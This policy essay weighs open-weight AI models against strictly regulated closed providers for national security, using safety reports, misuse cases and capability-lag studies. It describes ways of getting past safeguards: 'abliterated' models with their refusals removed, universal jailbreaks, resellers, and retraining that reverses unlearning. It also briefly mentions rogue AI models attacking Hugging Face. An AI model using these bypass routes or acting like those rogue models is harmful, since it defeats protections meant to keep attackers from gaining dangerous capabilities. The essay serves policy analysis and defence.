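# Open-weight AI models or a strictly regulated provider: which serves national security better?

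## What exactly is the choice, and which security goals are at stake?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Developers in China and the United States now publish open-weight models that are not far behind the best commercial systems, and governments have to decide whether that serves or harms national security. The main alternative is for the most capable models to stay with strictly regulated companies that sell access to them over the internet. Only the most capable models are in dispute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

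### Weights and their publication

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over vast numbers of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights store everything the model has learned, including its ability to find flaws in software and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

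With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without releasing the weights. Bengio and colleagues place these options on a scale from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are published with no restrictions on use. The distinction that matters for security is between using a model as a service and having a copy of its weights.

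People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most don't qualify. Most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, and some models, such as Meta's Llama, come with restrictive licence terms. The missing data and code matter to researchers who want to trace how a model came to behave as it does, but an attacker needs only the weights.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. A provider that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier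 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This concession is more credible because Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open weights itself.

When a model's dangers are uncertain, its developer has a reason to wait before releasing the weights, because they can be released later but cannot be recalled once published. But waiting also keeps the model from people who would have used it in the meantime, including defenders, and it gains little if another developer soon publishes a substitute, meaning a model good enough for the same purpose.

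### The strictly regulated provider

A strictly regulated provider is a company that may sell access to a closed model only under binding duties. It has to test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand, protect the weights against theft, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off offenders, and let outside auditors verify that it does all this. The duties have to be binding because a company can drop voluntary ones when they become expensive. If a closed model's provider has no such duties, the model's record, good or bad, is weak evidence about what strict regulation would achieve.

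Governments also have options beyond these two. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues list intermediate forms such as staged release and controlled download for approved users. These schemes are easier to judge once the security effects of the two main options are clear.

### Four security goals

"National security" covers several aims, and a release decision can serve one while damaging another. Four of them matter here.

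1. Preventing cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone individuals. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors already use AI tools in real cyber operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.
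2. Keeping rival states from gaining an advantage. A rival can take a model that someone else has published, or it can train a better one of its own. Publication hands over the first directly. It affects a rival's own training less directly, for example by giving its researchers a strong model to study and build on.
3. Equipping defenders and the state's own agencies. Security teams can inspect and adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines during an incident, as Tse and colleagues point out. An agency with secret data has a similar interest in a model that sends nothing to an outside company.
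4. Avoiding dependence on one supplier or on a foreign power. Closed providers can create the first kind of dependence, popular foreign open-weight models the second. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, China hawks in Washington fear that Beijing is using such models to hook American companies. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

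These goals involve different adversaries. An opportunistic attacker uses only what is cheap and easy to obtain. If a developer withholds a model, a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or a well-funded group, can train, steal or copy a substitute, or wait for a foreign release. Sophisticated adversaries can also make opportunistic ones more capable. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download.

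In July 2026, guardrails meant to deny help to attackers also denied it to a defender. Rogue OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, but failed because the model's guardrails could not verify that Hugging Face was the victim. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and contained the attack "very quickly", Jernite said in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of the CNBC report. This meant that an American company relied on a Chinese model, which bears on the question of dependence. However, this is one company's account, and its business depends on open models. A provider that had verified Hugging Face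 as a customer in advance might have allowed the same requests.

### Marginal risk

Publishing an open-weight model that could help an attacker does not necessarily make anyone less safe, because the attacker may already have something just as good. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. By this measure, a release can also lower a risk, for instance by helping defenders. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a demanding version of this test, which counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation.

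The answer can depend on what a newly released model is compared with. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, the practical know-how an attacker would need in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that the best models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models whose weights were already public, performed comparably, so on this test the release added little to what anyone could already download, even though the scores look alarming on their own.

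Small additions can accumulate, however. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten successive releases raises the chance of some attack by 10% over its previous level. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but after the tenth release the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem, and a government that looks at one release at a time will miss it.

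A person with the weights can retrain the model, so Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most dangerous version a capable actor could make, rather than the version they publish. Few evaluations so far compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. The measurements therefore don't yet support strong claims in either direction.

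### Two rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison considers each option as governments and companies would really run it. It should not set a perfectly supervised provider against a careless release of open weights, or thorough volunteer testing of open models against a monopolist that leaks its weights. American supervision has been light. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a plan of August 2026 under which review of advanced models would be voluntary and cheaper open models would be exempt. Keeping weights private also does not make them safe from theft. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

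Open release also does not always deliver what it promises. More outsiders can look for flaws in a published model, but Bengio and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that anyone finds them. Nor can everyone run the largest open-weight models. Serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues observe, and that limits small defenders as well as small attackers.

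A country's law binds only its own developers. If Washington forbade American companies to publish weights, Chinese companies could continue, and their models would still reach American criminals and hospitals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and persist once weights are released. However, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

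If American companies stopped releasing open weights, other countries' open-weight models would still be available, and any estimate of what a domestic restriction prevents has to account for them. This comparison can also favour restraint. If the models that American companies keep closed are well ahead of anything published abroad, withholding them keeps the best available tools out of circulation for as long as the lead lasts.

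### The exchange of July 2026

The sides in this debate stated their positions publicly and fairly precisely within four days in July 2026. The trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered countermeasures, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models appeared four days before the industry responded.

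The answer was an open letter dated Friday 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Published counts of its signatories differ because the list kept growing. The first version had 25, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the official signatory page, gave more than 270 a day later. The full list in Microsoft's later PDF has 273 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* describes a separate letter of 22 July from more than 200 startups, which is easy to confuse with this one.

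The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argue that American leadership depends less on owning the single best model than on whether AI spreads through factories, hospitals and small firms. Open weights speed that spread, they say, because organisations can adapt a model and run it where they like. They concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because intruders can breach it, outsiders cannot see it fail, and reliance on a few providers makes each one a single point of failure. They defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as ordinary practice and want targeted legal remedies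 against unlawful copying.

The letter contains no measurements to support the security claims. It relies on the history of open-source software, where public code let many people find and repair faults. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can yet read billions of weights that way.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His primary fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. His second concern is the misuse of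 AI for cyber or biological attacks, together with models that do not reliably follow human intentions. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk in this second category. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither threat, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for three measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop the smuggling, because without American chips China cannot train more powerful models than American companies can. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have and come within months of the American frontier. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. He conceded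 that the testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement, a demanding condition. He thinks China could agree to testing for biological weapons, where doing so would also serve its own interest.

Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defenders most directly in biology, where an attacker might move quickly and a defence could take years. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that a White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models.

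Neither document defends either option in its pure form. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, and Amodei's mandatory tests would still let a developer publish the weights of a model that passes. They differ on when a restriction may begin. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to find the danger before release. The two positions are close if a harm shown in a test counts as demonstrated, but if the harm has to happen in the world first, the weights will already be public when the protection starts.

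## What can a provider control that nobody can control once weights are public?

A company that hosts a closed model sees each request. It can refuse the request, investigate and close the account that sent it, and fix any weakness that let it through. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. How much this matters depends on how well providers' controls work in practice and on whether developers can build safeguards into the weights that a hostile owner cannot remove.

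### One harmful request through a hosted service

A provider can control who uses its model. Suppose a man with some laboratory training wants a hosted model to plan experiments that would make a virus spread more easily. He first needs an account, and most providers ask for an email address and a means of payment. Anthropic also accepts customers only in certain countries, and providers can restrict their most sensitive functions to people whose identity or institution they have checked.

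An automated screening program, called a classifier, checks a user's message as it comes in. If the message passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline dangerous requests. If the model answers, another classifier can block the answer before the user sees it. These layers work within seconds, but they check little more than the current conversation.

A harmless-looking question about laboratory technique may be part of a dangerous plan, so providers also look at what an account does over days or weeks. Staff who investigate one suspicious account can link it to others and ban the whole group. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That figure covers breaches of any of its terms, including use from unsupported countries, so it does not measure how many users were dangerous. Some of the bans were mistakes, and the company reversed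 42,000 after about 398,000 users appealed.

A provider can also report misuse to the authorities, which is routine for child abuse material. In the same six months Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, most of them after matching files with known material. Anthropic decides case by case whether to report hacking and weapons work.

The last step is to repair the safeguard. After one cybercrime case, Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of attack, added a new detection method and passed technical traces of the attack to the authorities (Anthropic, 2025).

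### The same request on a downloaded model

If the man downloads an open-weight model instead, most of these steps disappear. He needs no account with the developer, and no classifier screens his messages or the model's answers unless he installs one. Nobody can notice a pattern in his requests over several weeks, so nobody bans or reports him. Later corrections to the model do not reach his copy. A company that runs open-weight models for paying customers can restore some of these controls, but a customer it turns away can take the same model to another host or run it on his own machine.

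The downloaded model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but basic techniques remove them cheaply, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The man does not have to do this himself, because other people publish versions with the refusals already removed, which they call "abliterated". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. The count does not measure how capable these models are, and many of them may be variants of the same few originals.

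Reporting a flaw also achieves less once weights are public. Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, in a week. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard or to CBS News's request for comment when the report appeared. Even a prompt fix would have reached only the version on Moonshot's own servers and later releases.

Safeguards that a skilled person can strip out do almost nothing against a sophisticated adversary, but they still stop some opportunistic attackers. To get past a refusal, an opportunistic attacker has to know that abliterated versions (models with their refusals removed) exist, find one that works well and run it, and the most capable models need hardware that few people own. Some will give up at each stage, especially those who act on impulse. Opportunistic attackers also tend to ask openly, which makes their requests easier to recognize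 and refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that overt malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. However, this argument is based on the effort required, without a count of people who gave up, and it gets weaker whenever someone publishes an abliterated model that is easier to install.

### What Anthropic caught in 2026

The same work by Anthropic, published in September 2026, describes in detail how a provider detects misuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in ways that could support biological weapons development.

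The first of these began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread better and evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but a military research institute was to carry it out. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

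The operator returned within days. It also began sending more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would reject. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude gave editorial help with the write-up. The provider's controls worked as intended, from the first blocked request to the report to the authorities, but they only delayed a determined group that had access to other models.

In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers made the service much less useful to the researcher, though they did not block access entirely.

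The other three cases went less well. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5, a far more capable model, draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two researchers worked on toxins and venoms largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons from novices. Their new compounds could become medicines or poisons. Stricter filters would have stopped more of this work but also more legitimate research, much as guardrails stopped Hugging Face's defenders in July. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* opens by saying that the company "blocked" the scientists. Anthropic did eventually block their accounts, but only after much of their work had gone unblocked.

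Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and nothing it published shows that their work contributed to a weapon. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows how much it missed, and outsiders cannot check the account because the company did not name the countries, institutions or biological agents. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. That conclusion suits a business that sells closed access, but the three cases that got past the filters do support it.

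Suspending accounts also had limited effect in two cases of conventional weapons work, because neither actor needed Anthropic to continue. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that work without Claude. In China, a researcher who wrote software for choosing air-defence targets, with Taiwan as the default scenario, ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

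But in all these cases the provider could see the plans that users typed into its service, and could pass what it found to governments that might otherwise never have heard of them. If these users had run only downloaded models on their own machines, no provider would have seen anything. This intelligence is valuable even where a ban fails, but providers will keep getting it only as long as such users think a foreign hosted model is worth the risk of exposure.

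### How long hosted safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having experts look for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested, including those hosted by a provider, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

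Bypassing a model's safeguards now takes more effort, though. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past the first model's protection against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second.

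This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, so it does not establish a general trend. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's attack team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely known attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute concludes that safeguards are strong where developers have put effort into them.

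By Davies' figures, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But the institute also found that the worst-defended closed systems were compromised about as quickly as open-weight models. A closed provider that neglects its filters therefore offers little extra protection when a user makes a harmful request, although it can still monitor use, ban users and fix weaknesses. A law that only required developers to keep their weights private would not be enough to achieve the seven-hour result.

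There is little more recent evidence. In May 2026 the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the earlier ten minutes for non-biological content, strong protection may have spread beyond biology, but one newspaper figure for one product is not enough to establish that.

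An intelligence service can easily spare seven hours of expert work, but the institute expects the task to take a novice far longer. Even after someone finds an attack that works, the provider may ban the accounts they use or repair the model. A model that complies may also give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot follow. The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it values them because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

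That delay matters more as the models behind the safeguards improve. In December 2026 the institute reported a test it had run with the safeguards switched off. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network with hardened defences in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because no human defenders watched the network and a configuration error gave the models an easier start. Still, customers of a hosted model can reach this ability only through its safeguards. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could use the ability, and the only barrier would be the model's refusals, which can be removed.

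### Safeguards that survive publication

Researchers are looking for safeguards that work even when the weights are public. The simplest is data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training text. An attacker cannot recover specialist knowledge of viruses from a model that was never trained on it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measures how well filtering works. A score of 1 means that the filtered model predicts text on a subject as accurately as an ordinary model trained on everything, and a score of 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, the filtered model scored 0.99 on a topic left in its training data and 0.65 on one taken out. Small models owe much of their accuracy on any subject to a general command of language, which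 helps explain why the second score was not lower. With realistic data, the score on excluded subjects fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which suggests that filtering works better at larger scale.

Filtering removes only what someone has identified. When the researchers labelled just half of the training data, the filtered models' average score on excluded subjects was 0.85, so the models had still learned much of the excluded knowledge. An owner with enough text and computing power can also teach a model what its developer left out, and Roland and colleagues expect this to recover part of the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute considers the evidence for filtering preliminary and remains unsure how precisely developers can remove harmful abilities without losing useful ones.

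Other researchers start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to make that material hard to recover. In "unlearning", the developer alters the finished weights to erase particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant designs are meant to make harmful retraining fail. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to make its predictions on forbidden subjects as uncertain as possible. They then retrained the model on 512 passages from each forbidden subject, about half a million word fragments. This was roughly a thirty-thousandth the size of the original training text, but it reversed most of the unlearning. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that critics fault unlearning and tamper resistance either for weakening useful abilities or for failing to prevent circumvention, though the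 three researchers themselves think it is too early to dismiss these methods.

Roland's team, from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a different design called GRAM. The network has a large shared core, and each layer also has a small module for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module process it together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only part of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. On general text, training always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without the modules. After training, the developer can remove a module, which removes most of the network's specialist knowledge of that subject.

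The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM preserved and removed knowledge about as well as data filtering. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version of a model, five in this experiment, while GRAM produced all five from a single run. Its four modules can be combined freely, which allows 16 versions. When half the data was unlabelled, GRAM removed knowledge better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects while filtering scored 0.85. The researchers' explanation is that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on its subject.

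A provider could use such a model to give vetted virologists the virology module and everyone else a version without it. A developer could also publish the weights with the sensitive modules removed and keep the complete model for approved customers. It would then have to choose between open and closed only for the model's most dangerous parts.

However, the largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights, and the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. They measured how well the models predict text, not how well they can plan an experiment or break into a network. They do not know what happens to the separation when a developer later trains the raw model to behave as an assistant. In the retraining test, they assumed an attacker with little data, but a well-funded one would have more. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate. Cybersecurity is probably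 a hard case, because attackers and the engineers who repair software use much the same skill to find flaws.

### Tests before an irreversible release

Without proven protection of this kind, the developer of a powerful open-weight model depends heavily on tests before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, whose biology scores came close to those of its closed counterpart, unusually thoroughly. Özcan and colleagues recount that the company postponed the release in July 2025 and retrained the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* summarizes the same tests less reassuringly, stating that the release could add new biological capabilities. Both summaries can be right if the addition was small.

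OpenAI made this decision under its own framework, without outside oversight. Its retraining was meant to anticipate how others might modify the model, and users have since published hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, which have had their refusals removed. OpenAI was right to test for this, but other developers had no obligation to do the same. Within weeks of OpenAI's decision, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

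David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Opus 4.6 is a closed model, Anthropic could sell access to it with filters and tighten them as it learned more. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to resolve it before publishing the weights.

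Test results also go out of date. In two weeks of concentrated work, the UK AI Security Institute raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. It improved the model's instructions and tools without changing the weights. Anyone with a downloaded model can keep making such improvements for years after release. If a hosted model becomes more capable this way, its provider can tighten the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has to leave enough safety margin at release to cover later improvements.

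## How long does withholding weights keep a capability from adversaries?

Withholding a model's weights delays an adversary only until it finds a substitute. For most attackers, the substitute is an open-weight model from another developer. In 2026, the best of these generally came out four to seven months after the closed models they matched. A state has other ways to get a substitute that public tests do not record, and some may be faster.

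### Five routes to a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that analysts have to estimate the delay separately for each kind of actor, because a route that is open to an intelligence service may be closed to a criminal gang. There are five main routes:

- Independent training. Only a state or a large company can afford the money and the advanced chips that this takes. If a state trains a model in secret, outsiders may not learn how capable it is.
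- Foreign release. Anyone can download weights that a developer abroad has published, so this is the main route for small groups, although they may struggle to run the largest models.
- Distillation. Copying a closed model from its answers takes bulk access to it, computing power and a skilled team, so companies and states can do it on a large scale and small groups only on a small one.
- Theft. Someone who steals the weights gets the model itself, with none of the provider's filters around it. Intelligence services are the likeliest thieves, and their chances depend on how well the provider guards the weights.
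- Access bought through intermediaries. Resellers offer the use of a closed model to people whom its provider would turn away, as some did for the scientists whom Anthropic caught using Claude. Small groups can afford this, but the provider's safeguards still apply to them.

An actor with several routes to a capability needs only one to work. In Commey's simplest model, each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, and these chances add together. If a state has two independent routes that would each take two years on average, its average wait is one year, and blocking one route raises that to two. A gang with only one route cannot get the capability if that route is blocked.

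The routes affect one another. A foreign company may distil a closed model into its own and then publish the weights, and a gang can then download a model it could never have trained. Much of what small groups can get therefore depends on what large developers manage to copy and choose to publish.

Whether a model counts as a substitute also depends on what it is used for. Commey points out that a model may be good enough to find flaws in software but unable to carry out an intrusion on its own. The delay can therefore end for one kind of attack while it continues for another.

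### Measuring the lag

To measure a capability lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached GLM-5.2's score, so a government cannot infer from it how long an open-weight model would take to catch up with Fable 5.

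A government deciding whether its companies should withhold the weights of today's best model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match it, which nobody can know until one has. Past lags are a reasonable guide when closed models are improving steadily, but a poor one just after a sudden jump.

### The British study of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when that model was released.

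The first part of the study had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 were within reach of someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited an experienced practitioner, and 8 called for an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

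In the second part, the models attacked simulated computer networks without human help. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

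AISI concludes from these results that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

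The lag was longer in 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September of that year were six to ten months behind. AISI had not previously published an analysis of the gap, so outsiders have less evidence for the trend than for the 2026 result.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with an open-weight model, which may partly make up for its lower skill. AISI ran the open-weight models on third-party servers, so the real costs may differ from these prices.

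AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. But the simulated networks have no defenders or alarms, so a model that takes over one might fail against a well-protected company. The results also don't cover biology or other fields.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026. In April, two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. The most important limit of the GLM-5.2 result, AISI warns, is that it does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

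### Other estimates

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar figure for hacking, finding it about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In overall ability, however, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models trail by about 5.7 months in offensive hacking, The Decoder reported.

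Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points on its index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

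These estimates all put the lag in months, but they differ on whether it is shrinking. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's figure for hacking fell. Both could be right, since hacking is only one skill and open-weight developers started further behind in it. A government should not count on a year's lag or assume that the lag is about to vanish.

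### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute of July 2026, launched as a hosted service on 16 July, and the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

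The institutes used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public benchmark. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building one for each of 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The model might only crash the program, or it might go on to read and alter the program's memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

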